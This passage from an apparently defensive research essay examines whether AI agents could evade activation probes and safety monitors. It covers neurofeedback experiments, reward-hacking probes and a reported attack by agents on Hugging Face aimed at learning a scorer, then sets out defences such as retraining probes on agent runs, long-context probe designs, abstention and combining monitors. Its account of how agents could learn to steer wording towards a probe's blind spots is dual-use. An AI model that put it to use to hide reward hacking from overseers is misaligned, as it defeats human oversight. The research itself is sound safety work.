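Probes can reverse, attributions can shift and verbalisers can invent details without any model causing these failures on purpose. A model that could cause them on purpose would be harder to guard against, because after each repair it could look for the failures that remained.

### What deliberate steering requires

Suppose the translation agent keeps skipping failing tests and tries to keep the engineers' reward-hacking probe from detecting this. It would need a motive, a signal that shows where the probe fails, enough attempts to learn from that signal, and ways to change its text while still translating the program.

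If the harness blocks every action the probe flags, an agent that is only trying to finish its task has a reason to avoid flags, even if it has no intent to deceive. Training on long tasks can similarly give a model a reason to shift its own inputs.

The signal is harder to get because the agent never sees the probe's direction $w$ or offset $b$, and it normally doesn't see the score either. It may notice which actions the harness blocks, but a block carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show which part of a long context raised the score. A falling score can also mislead the agent, since the score should fall when it stops cheating. To evade the probe, it has to find text that lowers the score while it keeps cheating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that about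 700 OpenAI agents seem to have attacked the company Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked.

How much an agent risks by attempting a hack depends on what happens after an alarm. If the engineers stop the agent at the first alarm and the probe has an independent 90% chance of catching each hack, the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting three hacks past it. If the harness only blocks the action and lets the agent try again, the agent loses almost nothing when it is caught.

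The agent also has to keep doing its job, so it can choose how to word its notes but can't fill them with whatever text would lower the score.

Most experiments on deliberate steering remove these obstacles. The researchers tell the model to move a score, show it its progress, and give it no other task. A model that fails under these conditions would probably also fail in a real job, but success shows only that part of the ability exists.

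### The dispute over neurofeedback

In human neurofeedback, a scanner records a person's brain activity while they look at something, such as a frightening picture of a spider. Software turns the recording into a single number and displays it, and the person looks for a mental strategy that changes the number. People and animals have learned to control single neurons this way. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to language models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They note that experiments on people usually last hours or days and rely on lasting changes in the brain, whereas a language model's weights stay fixed during a conversation.

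The researchers chose a direction in activation space, such as one that separates moral from immoral sentences, and labelled example sentences 1 or 0 according to where their activations fell along it. They showed models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families up to 256 labelled examples, then asked them to imitate one of the labels. In one version of the task, the model wrote a new sentence. In the other, the researchers supplied a random sentence, so the model could comply only by changing its activations.

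The activations moved in the requested direction in both versions, but much further when the model wrote the sentence itself. Control improved with more examples and was generally stronger in larger models and deeper layers. It was also stronger for the moral direction than for directions with no clear meaning. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote freely, it could sometimes push its activations beyond their usual range. Ji-An and colleagues warned that models might use this ability to deceive safety detectors.

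One result suggests that the control was imprecise. When a direction accounted for much of the natural variation in a model's activations, examples labelled along that direction usually moved the activations along it less than examples labelled along other directions did.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) object in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that the labelled examples show the model what to write. If the sentences labelled 1 are about helping people and those labelled 0 are about harming them, a model can write another sentence about helping people, and its activations will move in the right direction as a side effect. Supplying the sentence instead of letting the model write it doesn't fully solve this problem, because the activations may still reflect the sentence about helping people that the model was preparing to write.

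They therefore require *privileged access*. A model has privileged access to a quantity if its internal states contain that quantity but an observer who sees only its inputs and outputs can't reliably work it out. They illustrate the difference with earlier work on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Song and colleagues found that models' seemingly accurate reports of their own temperature followed the style of the text. After writing a "crazy" sentence, a model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting, and another model could guess the temperature just as well from the text.

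In their own test, Aoki and colleagues asked the model to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns while trying to maximise a score, without telling it what the score measured. The score came from a probe for sentiment, morality or truth. A higher probe output earned a higher score in some sessions and a lower score in others, and in the rest the scores were random. If the model can control its activations, it should push the probe's output up in the first kind of session and down in the second.

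On the sentiment task, the probe's output at the middle layer rose in all three conditions, so the feedback did not cause most of the increase. The researchers ran 120 statistical tests across four models, three datasets and five layers, using both the probe's output and the model's own judgement of the sentence. The difference was significant and in the right direction in 45 of them, far more than chance would produce. But more than half of these came from the sentiment dataset, and Qwen3-32B succeeded less often than the smaller Qwen3-8B.

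The effects were also small, always below half a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, a difference of half a standard deviation means that a random output from a session rewarding high outputs scores higher than one from a session rewarding low outputs about 64% of the time, versus 50% by chance. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models did not show reliable control, but note that failing this test doesn't prove a model lacks the ability.

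### Comparing a model with outside writers

These two studies left the main disagreement open. Perhaps the models in the first study succeeded only by learning which sentences scored well, as the critics suspected, but the second study didn't show this directly. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, separated three explanations for a score that moves as requested:

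1. The writer learns from the conversation which sentences raise or lower the score. This needs no access to anyone's activations.
2. The model uses access to its own activations to choose its sentences.
3. The model changes how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it.

In the first experiment, one model wrote sentences and another model, the *subject*, read them. After every sentence, the writer received a score computed from the subject's activations. Each of five models wrote for all five, including itself. If a model could use its own activations to choose sentences, it should move its own scores further than another equally skilled writer could.

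The researchers made most of the readouts hard to guess from the text. Only six of the 42 were probes for sentiment, morality or truth. The others included directions with no obvious meaning, directions that a separate model of sentence meaning couldn't predict from the words, and measures of how sharply the activations turn from one token to the next. The researchers scaled each readout so that the middle 98% of ordinary sentences covered 100 points.

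The feedback could be puzzling. In one session, Qwen3.5-27B was trying to raise one of its own readouts and wrote a sentence about an ancient library full of secrets, which scored 78. It then wrote a very similar sentence about a mysterious artifact, which scored 21.

Scores can also change because a conversation gets longer, so each session had a twin with random scores. If $\tau^{\max}$ is the average difference between real and twin sessions when the model tries to raise the score, and $\tau^{\min}$ is the same difference when it tries to lower it, the measure of control is

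$$\tau^{\max} - \tau^{\min}.$$

Suppose real feedback raises the score by 3 points when the model tries to raise it and by 1 point when the model tries to lower it. The measure is then 2, even though the model never lowered the score.

To compare a model with outsiders, the researchers described the effect of writer $W$ on subject $S$ as

$$\text{effect}(W \to S) \approx m + a_W + b_S,$$

where $m$ is the average effect, $a_W$ is the writer's skill and $b_S$ is how easily the subject's readouts move. They estimated these numbers only from pairs of different models. If the average effect is 5 points, a model's skill adds 12 and its readouts are easy enough to move to add 3, it should move its own readouts by 20 points. Only a larger effect would suggest that it benefits from access to its own activations.

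After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own readouts by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. The other three models moved theirs by no more than one point. But Gemma and Qwen moved other models' readouts by similar amounts, and no model did significantly better on itself than the formula predicted. The two weakest writers, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B, couldn't move Gemma's or Qwen's readouts either. If Gemma and Qwen had been changing how they processed the sentences, their readouts should have moved no matter which model wrote them. Gemma and Qwen had therefore learned, at least in part, which sentences scored well.

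The second experiment placed the same sentence in the models' replies for 30 turns, instead of letting them write, and showed them a score each time. It tested ten models with between 9 and 32 billion parameters. Any response to the instructions had to come from a change in how the model processed that sentence. Three models showed such a response, with a difference that reached 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B. The other seven stayed within 0.2 points of zero.

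The effect in the two Qwen models appeared within a few turns and lasted. It was mostly in readouts taken two thirds of the way through the network, and telling the models how the score worked made no difference. Gemma's effect appeared only in the last few turns and depended on telling the model how the score worked.

Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right. When models wrote freely, most of their control probably came from learning which sentences produce which readings, but a few models can also change how they process a fixed sentence.

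The difference in size matters for monitoring. If ordinary sentences' scores follow a normal distribution, one standard deviation is about 21.5 points on this scale. The lie-detecting probe in the earlier example catches 37% of lies at a 1% false alarm rate. Lowering the scores of lies by 1.8 points would reduce detection to 34%, and lowering them by 24 points would reduce it to about 7%. The 7% figure is only an illustration, because the experiments didn't show that a model can produce the larger change while still lying.

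### Trying to lower a safety monitor's score

Baldelli and colleagues also tested whether models could evade probes for deception, falsehood, immoral actions, negative sentiment, negative emotion and formal style. They gave eight models sentences that a probe had flagged, such as a salesperson's false claim about a dog breed's health. Each sentence stayed fixed for 20 turns while the model tried to raise or lower the probe's score.

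Averaged over the six probes, no model learned to lower its scores. Qwen3.5-27B scored about one point higher when told to raise the score than when told to lower it, but its score rose under both instructions. Three other models showed the reverse, with differences of up to one point, mostly when the researchers named the concept that the probe detected and suggested a mental strategy. Asking a model to lower the score often raised it, perhaps because the instructions themselves evoked the concept.

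In a further test, the models could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before each fixed sentence. Reasoning made the results noisier but didn't produce lasting control. Qwen3.5-27B reached a positive difference of up to five points in the early turns, then moved in the wrong direction from the seventh turn. It showed a lasting effect on the truth probe when it wasn't told what the score measured, but with six probes, eight models and two sets of instructions, an isolated success is weak evidence.

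Unwillingness could explain some of the failures, but probably not most of them. Before these experiments, the researchers let six of the models reply freely and used another model to judge whether they were willing to do the task. It judged them willing in 86% of cases overall, but only 77% for Qwen3-32B.

The probes' scores for the same fixed sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. For these models, a long conversation changed the reading far more than the models' deliberate attempts did. There is no reason to expect drift to favour low scores, but engineers who see a large change in a probe's reading should suspect the length and content of the conversation before suspecting the model of hiding something.

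### Why free writing is the closest case

An agent steers its own inputs by writing them, so its situation is closer to the experiment with free writing than to the ones with a fixed sentence. The translation agent can describe a skipped test in many ways, and different descriptions produce different activations when it reads its notes later. If it can choose a description that gives a low score, it doesn't have to control how it processes that description.

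A model doesn't need self-knowledge to steer its own readouts. An outside writer learned to move another model's readouts using only sentences and their scores, without access to the activations. An agent could also learn to move its own readouts from the scores alone, and a sub-agent could move the main agent's readouts through the summaries it returns. Poor results on introspection tests are therefore little reassurance that a model can't steer its readouts when it writes freely.

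A strategy that relies on wording leaves evidence in the text. If the agent starts describing the same shortcut in blander terms after each alarm, engineers can see the change in the log. They could also run the original wording through the model and compare the probe's readings for the two versions. Neither check would reveal a model that changed its activations while repeating the same sentence.

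Free writing in the experiments was also easier than an agent's work, because the writers only had to produce a sentence of 10 to 20 words on any subject, while an agent has to write notes that help it finish its job. Ji-An and colleagues expect real evasion to fall between free writing and a fixed sentence, probably closer to free writing because there are so many possible texts.

A model can also move a probe's score without fooling the probe. When a model in their study moved its activations in the moral direction by writing a moral sentence, the morality probe's reading was correct. It would have been wrong only if the sentence had remained immoral. Similarly, if the translation agent lowers its score by fixing the test, the engineers have no reason to object. An experiment on evasion therefore has to keep the bad behaviour in place. The tests with flagged sentences did this, but they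 didn't let the models choose their words.

### Introspection and thinking about a named concept

A model that could inspect its own activations might need less feedback. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested for this ability by adding the activation pattern for a concept to a Claude model as it ran, then asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. In one example, the pattern represented text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept, so it must have used internal information.

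Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and identified the injected concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at the best layer and strength. Other models did so less often. Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable, that injection is an unnatural situation, and that models often add details about their experience that nobody can verify.

Even reliable introspection wouldn't be enough to evade a probe. The probe's score is $w \cdot h + b$, and introspection could at best tell the model something about its activation $h$. The model would still have to guess the direction $w$. That is easier when it knows which concept the probe detects, but models in the neurofeedback experiments had this information and still couldn't lower the score.

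Lindsey also tested whether models can control their internal representations, by asking them to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. The models represented the word more strongly when asked to think about it. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect, while mentioning it in a positive or negative sentence had a weaker effect or none. The less capable models typically showed a larger gap between the two instructions, so this form of control didn't improve with general ability. Lindsey notes that the activations might partly reflect a plan to write about the word, an objection that also applies to the first neurofeedback study.

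*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. The researchers measured how far a model's activations moved along the direction for a concept, such as bread, while the model copied a neutral sentence. The baseline was the same task with no mention of the concept.

The table gives results for seven of the models. "Raising" is how far the concept rose above the baseline when the model tried to think about it, and "lowering" is how far it fell below the baseline when the model tried not to. Both are measured in standard deviations of the baseline, at the layer where the effect was greatest. A negative number for lowering means the concept stayed above the baseline at every layer.

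| Model | Raising | Lowering | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.12 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Qwen 3-Coder 480B | 10.93 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| GLM 5.2 744B | 7.11 | −0.13 | 0.27 |

Nearly all the models could raise a concept's strength, and most could also vary it across four requested levels in roughly the right order. Attempts to lower it mostly returned it to the baseline. Models were better at placing a concept near the end of a sentence than at the start or in the middle, and none could confine it to a chosen layer.

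The overall score combines six measures of control. Each becomes a number $p_i$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for no control, and the score is

$$S = 2\,(p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4 p_5 p_6)^{1/6} - 1.$$

No model could target a layer, so none could score much higher than 0.78, the score for perfect control on five measures and none on the sixth. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller and older models, scored highest, and newer models often scored lower than their predecessors in the same family.

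Lowering is the most important of the six measures for monitoring, and it does not improve with model size. Three of the five largest models couldn't lower the concept to the baseline at any layer. Only Gemma 4 31B pushed it more than one standard deviation below the baseline.

Kowalski and colleagues nevertheless report that models can get past monitors with this control. For most models, linear probes with a 1% false alarm rate flagged nearly every case in which the model was thinking about the concept, but only 5% to 21% of cases in which it was trying not to. A natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B mentioned the concept in 32% of cases when the model was thinking about it, and in none of 500 cases when it was trying not to. Activation oracles showed a similar difference.

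These figures don't show that a model can evade a probe. A model can copy a sentence about a bus without thinking about bread, so a low score on a bread probe may be accurate. A reward hack is different because the agent probably has to represent the shortcut in order to use it. To show evasion, an experiment would have to make the model use a concept in its answer while hiding that concept from the probe.

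In a harder task, Kowalski and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B factor polynomials while thinking about an unrelated concept. The concept remained detectable at most difficulty levels, even as accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest problems to 11% on the hardest. Gemma could therefore change a readout without making its answers worse. But it did this by adding an irrelevant concept, which is easier than removing one that the task requires.

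Some representations may also be easier to control than others. According to Baldelli and colleagues' summary of research by Gurnee and colleagues, models use a small set of representations for reasoning and can adjust them on instruction. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which is based on that research, compares these representations with brain activity that people can describe and control, as opposed to processing they don't notice. Nobody has established whether the directions that safety probes use belong to this set.

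### From small models to frontier models

These experiments give reasons both to discount the threat and to take it seriously. The models were explicitly asked to move the score and saw a precise number right after every attempt, yet they moved it by two points at most when the sentence was fixed. An agent at work would normally have much poorer information, especially if engineers withhold the probe's scores from it.

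The neurofeedback models that moved their scores had 27 to 31 billion parameters, and frontier models are far stronger. Evidence on whether control grows with ability is mixed. Control increased with model size in the first neurofeedback study, but not in the study of 25 models. Of the ten models tested with a fixed sentence, the three that succeeded were among the larger ones, but two models with 32 billion parameters failed. Kowalski and colleagues also found that control increased during the training of two Olmo models, although no stage of training targeted it. Their overall scores rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training to about 0.4 at the end.

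Free writing is the more likely route to improvement. It depends on finding which sentences score well, and stronger models are generally better at finding such patterns. Gemma's 24 points came from 20 attempts with no tools. A frontier agent could make more attempts, keep records and analyse the results with software. Small effects in models of this size are therefore weak evidence that a frontier agent with access to its scores would also fail.

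These results all come from models that were not trained to evade a monitor, but other research has found that training can teach models to do so.

No experiment has tested the most relevant combination, because the free-writing experiment used mostly arbitrary readouts and the experiments with flagged sentences didn't let models choose their words. Researchers could test it by giving a strong agent a long coding task with a known reward hack. After each step, the agent would see the real probe score in half of the runs and a random score in the other half, and researchers would compare how many of its hacks the probe caught. If the agent hacked equally often in both halves but the probe caught fewer hacks when the scores were real, that would be evidence that the agent had learned to steer its notes towards the probe's failures.

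## Keeping explanations valid when the model shapes its inputs

An agent could drift into a tool's failure region even if no model ever learns to steer itself there. Some repairs address one tool or one kind of drift. For example, engineers can cap a model's movement along the Assistant Axis, read a probe after a fixed passage, smooth an attribution or reward a verbaliser for accuracy. Other defences apply to almost any explanation tool. Engineers will probably need several of them, because each one leaves some way for the low score at hour ten to be wrong.

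### Testing tools on the agent's own runs

The most direct way to learn whether a probe works at hour ten is to test it on states from hour ten. The agent can still shape its inputs, but the reference distribution now includes those inputs. If the agent often visits a region where the probe fails, the errors show up during validation, when engineers can still retrain the probe.

Ross and colleagues developed an algorithm of this kind, *DAgger* (short for "dataset aggregation"), for systems that learn to copy an expert. They first train a system on the expert's runs. The system then performs the task itself, and the expert gives the right action for every situation it encountered. They add these examples to all the earlier ones, train a new system on the whole collection, and repeat.

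One test of DAgger was a kart racing game on a track that floats in space. A system trained only on a human's laps kept falling off however many laps it was given, because the laps were nearly identical and never included recovery from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In Super Mario Bros., a system trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped early and the training data contained no examples of being stuck. DAgger helped less in handwriting recognition, where the system's own output supplies only one part of the input, the previous letter. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

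For a reward-hacking probe, the procedure would look like this:

1. Train the probe on whatever labelled examples exist, such as short chats.
2. Run the agent on real tasks with its usual harness, and record the activations.
3. Label a sample of states from those runs as reward hacking or not.
4. Add them to all the earlier examples, retrain the probe and return to step 2.

In the racing game, each new driver drives differently and meets new situations, so the rounds are essential. A probe that engineers only read doesn't change what the agent does, so one large round might be enough until the model or the harness changes. But if the harness blocks actions the probe flags, retraining the probe changes the agent's later inputs, and the engineers have to keep running rounds.

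Ross and colleagues prove that, if the loss is strongly convex and the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task $T$, at least one of the trained systems satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\hat\pi}}[\ell(s, \hat\pi)] \le \epsilon_N + O(1/T).$$

The left side is the system's average loss in the situations it creates for itself, and $\epsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best single system on all the situations collected. The guarantee is therefore weak when $\epsilon_N$ is large. If the direction that represents a hack reverses between contexts, as the factuality direction did in the conversations Lampinen and colleagues studied, no single linear probe fits both contexts, and more data won't lower $\epsilon_N$. The guarantee also bounds only the average loss, so all the errors could fall in the same hour.

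Getting labels is the main obstacle. The Mario expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state, so it could label any situation automatically. Nobody has a program that can determine whether an agent is gaming the tests at step 4,000 of a translation job. If one step in a thousand contains a hack, engineers would have to label about 100,000 random steps to find 100 hacks. At two minutes per step, that would take more than 3,300 hours. Reviewing only the steps that the probe scores highest would take less time, but it would not find the hacks that the probe misses.

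Telling a model to misbehave easily produces labelled examples, but they may not be the kind a probe needs to learn from. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares lies that two Llama models were instructed to tell with lies they told spontaneously. The probes' AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00 on the instructed lies. On the spontaneous lies, probes trained on a fixed dataset scored 0.54 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.53 for the 70-billion-parameter model, close to chance. Probes trained on the models' own responses scored 0.61 and 0.72. Using the model's own text helped, especially with the larger model, but it didn't make up for the lack of realistic lies in the training data.

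Some tools avoid the problem because their training data comes with answers. For example, an activation oracle can learn by predicting the next text, which is already in the log. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that switching this part of the training from web pages to the model's own written reasoning raised the oracles' average score, adjusted for guessing, from 0.244 to 0.274. The paper's explanation is that web text is often predictable from the earlier words alone, whereas a model's own next words depend on what it is representing. The improvement is modest, and engineers would still have to check that an oracle trained this way hasn't learned to overlook something present in every run.

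### Building probes that tolerate longer and stranger inputs

Engineers can also try to shrink the failure region before the agent reaches it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this for a commercial product. The team wanted probes that could recognise requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training on long prompts takes a lot of memory, so they trained mostly on short ones and asked which probe designs would still work on prompts of around 900,000 tokens.

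The simplest design averages a linear score over all the tokens, where $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j.$$

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts and 99.13% in long ones. If a hundred attack tokens each score 10 and harmless tokens each score −1, the average is 4.5 in a prompt of 200 tokens and −0.999 in a prompt of 900,000. Averaging would also hide a single reward hack in a ten-hour run. An *attention probe*, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 87.88% of attacks in long prompts.

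Their *MultiMax* probe looks for the highest score instead. A small neural network first turns each activation into a new list of numbers $y_j$. The probe then scores every token in several ways, using learned directions $v_1, \dots, v_H$, and adds up the highest value of each score:

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j).$$

When a probe uses the highest token score, harmless text can't dilute the result, but it gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off an alarm, a 1,000-token harmless prompt will set one off 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt will do so 59% of the time. One version of MultiMax caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

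As a compromise, the researchers chose a probe that takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average as its score. This reduces the effect of a single odd token and prevents distant harmless text from affecting the score. The table compares several designs. The overall error gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts | Overall error |
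|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of linear scores | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 30.50% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

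Training on long prompts worked slightly better than the chosen design but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. An automated search through about 2,500 designs also produced probes that take maxima, which is some evidence that this is the right kind of solution.

Even with a better design, the chosen probe missed a quarter of the attacks that unfolded over several turns, although its training data included such attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need varied training data as well as a suitable design to generalize broadly. Their data included harmless questions about security, so that the probes couldn't rely on the topic alone.

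In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how much variety in training helps *guard models*, language models trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, catch problems that nobody anticipated. They trained one guard model on six of seven kinds of misbehaviour and tested it on the seventh. For comparison, they trained six guard models on one kind each and counted how much of the seventh kind at least one of them caught. The single model did much better when the seventh kind was scheming or hidden tool use, but the results were similar for most of the other kinds. Variety itself therefore helps only sometimes, and much of the apparent benefit comes from training on something that resembles the test.

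Language models that read the text handle some unfamiliar inputs better than probes do, but running one on every prompt is expensive. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model in a *cascade*, which accepts prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those it scores above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to the language model. With about 8% of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty was large.

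A cascade helps only when the probe is unsure. If the translation agent's context has reversed the probe's reading, a hack gets a confidently low score and never reaches the language model. Sending a random sample of low-scoring steps to the language model as well would take little compute and would let the engineers estimate how often this happens.

None of these methods made much difference against attackers who adapt to the defence. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the chosen probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues studied only what users send to a model, and they leave open whether a probe can detect partway through a model's own run that something has gone wrong.

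### Recognising when a tool is out of its range

If engineers can't make a tool reliable everywhere, they can try to detect when it is outside its reliable range and have it *abstain*, meaning give no reading. The agent can still enter the failure region, but the engineers no longer rely on the tool there.

The usual approach measures how far an activation is from familiar ones. If familiar activations have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the *Mahalanobis distance* of an activation $h$ is

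$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}.$$

It divides each difference by the standard deviation of familiar activations in that direction. A shift of 3 counts as 3 where the standard deviation is 1, but as only 0.3 where it is 10. Engineers then choose a threshold that only a small share of familiar activations exceed, such as 1%.

Suppose the engineers take 1,000 readings during the translation job, 200 of them in unfamiliar states. The probe is wrong in 2% of familiar states and 30% of unfamiliar ones, so 76 readings are wrong. With the threshold at 1%, the distance flags 8 of the familiar states and, say, 120 of the unfamiliar ones. About 40 of the remaining 872 readings are wrong, so the error rate falls from 7.6% to 4.6%. The engineers then have to check the 128 flagged states some other way, even though the probe was right about roughly 92 of them.

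Even 8 needless checks a day may be too many. Keeping the chance of any false alarm across 1,000 familiar states to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.005% per state, assuming the states are independent. If the distances for familiar and unfamiliar states are normally distributed with equal spread, the detector would then catch about 10% of unfamiliar states instead of 60%. Thresholds that work for single chats are therefore hard to use in long runs.

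Feng and colleagues tested a version of this idea. They held back all seven kinds of misbehaviour from a guard model's training and set its threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. A guard model with 9 billion parameters caught 38.8% of the new misbehaviour on average. They then added a multiple of the activation distance to its score, so that the guard model flagged unfamiliar conversations on less evidence of harm. This raised detection to 44.8%, and adding a measure of how improbable the text was under a language model raised it to 45.7%. Combining guard models with these detectors helped more than making the guard model 20 times larger.

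The monitor still caught very few of the failures most like those of a working agent. With the activation distance included, it caught 8.5% of cases where the assistant hid its use of a tool, 2.7% of cases where the assistant lied about a missing tool or a failed call, and 1.8% of cases of insecure code. This is partly because a model's activations may not reflect differences that didn't matter in its training, so an input can be new in the way that matters and still produce a familiar activation. The measure of surprise was averaged over the whole conversation, which hid unusual tokens when there were only a few, as it did with the simplest Gemini probe.

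The distance was also large for harmless but unfamiliar inputs. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the monitor flagged 98.4% of them. After they added only 20 Swahili conversations to the familiar data, it flagged 7.6% and caught as much misbehaviour as before. This is encouraging for long runs, since a detector fitted on short chats might otherwise abstain for most of the run. Engineers could add a few ordinary runs to the familiar data, but they would have to check those runs for hacks first, because the detector would treat any they missed as normal.

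*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) compares several detectors that use other signs of novelty. One measures whether an activation lies in a sparser neighbourhood than its nearest neighbours do. Another counts sparse autoencoder features that never appeared in trusted data. This count might catch one new concept in an otherwise ordinary state, but it would be sensitive to small changes in wording because the features are.

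*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that looks at how the activation changes from one layer to the next. At the last token of the prompt, it computes the change $\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$ and scores it by

$$s_\ell = \left\| \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\|,$$

where $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of each component on clean data. It combines the scores from all the layers and abstains above a threshold. Using every layer matters because the signs of a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, appeared in the middle layers of Llama 3 and in the late layers of Gemma 2. The detector takes its reading before the model writes anything, so a harness could run it at every step of a task.

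If a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder reconstructs an activation unusually badly, engineers have good reason to ignore the features or description it produces for that activation. But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the description is true.

Engineers can also exclude unreliable regions of activation space when they build a tool. The *Jacobian lens* reads concepts from a model's middle layers using a linear map, which researchers compute by averaging gradients over many tokens. Some tokens give very noisy gradients that spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations, fits a separate map to each group and combines the maps with learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor readouts. The finished lens is still a single map that gives a reading for any activation, but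 engineers could keep a list of the discarded groups and distrust readings from activations in those groups.

The response to an abstention matters as much as the detector. If the harness lets the agent continue unmonitored after the tool abstains, hacks will be easiest to miss in unfamiliar states. An abstention should therefore trigger a different kind of check.

### Combining tools with different weaknesses

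A second tool helps if it works where the first one fails. The agent would then have to reach a state in both failure regions to go undetected. If two tools each miss 10% of hacks independently, both miss only 1%. But if each misses a share $p$ and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p).$$

If each tool misses a fraction $p = 0.1$ of cases and their misses have correlation $\rho = 0.5$, both tools miss 5.5% of cases. The second tool therefore catches less than half of the first tool's misses, instead of the nine tenths it would catch if the misses were independent.

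Drift can create this correlation even between tools that have nothing else in common. Suppose 90% of hacks happen in ordinary states, where each tool misses 2%, and 10% happen in drifted states, where each misses 60%. Each tool then misses 7.8% of hacks overall. Their misses are independent within each kind of state, yet both tools miss the same 3.6% of all hacks, about six times the 0.6% expected if their misses were independent overall. In the drifted states, where the agent may be by its tenth hour, both miss 36%. Engineers who measured the correlation only on short chats would see almost none of it.

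Feng and colleagues found that adding copies of the same tool did not help. They trained five guard models and used the highest of their scores, hoping that the models would disagree about unfamiliar conversations. But the scores were highly correlated, and the group caught 37.1% of the misbehaviour, slightly less than the 38.8% that one model caught alone.

Using a different probe for each kind of deception may work better than using one for all of them. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compares the single probe that does best on average across ten deception datasets with the best probe for each dataset. The results for the best probe on each dataset are optimistic, because those probes were chosen after seeing the results. Engineers don't know in advance which kind of deception they will meet, so they would have to run all the probes at once. With ten probes and the total false alarm rate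 limited to 1%, each probe could have a rate of only about 0.1%, and a threshold that strict would miss more of the deception.

Combining tools that use different evidence makes more sense. According to Taylor and colleagues, language models are now commonly used to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read the reasoning outperform those that see only the actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. A probe and a monitor that reads the reasoning can each catch things the other can't. But the reasoning is becoming less informative in some new models. Lindsey points to OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

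These tools can still make the same mistake when the text itself is wrong. If the translation agent's notes wrongly record that the user agreed to skip the tests, a language model reading those notes may accept the excuse, and the probe may give a low score for the same reason. The user's original messages, kept in a log the agent can't edit, provide a check that doesn't depend on the agent's account, as does a set of tests the agent never sees.

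Combining tools also works well in investigations where speed matters less, such as the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. When the tools disagree, investigators learn where to look next.

### Keeping readouts away from the model

The defences so far all concern the tool and its errors. Engineers can also keep the tool's output out of the agent's context and training, where it might push the model towards those errors.

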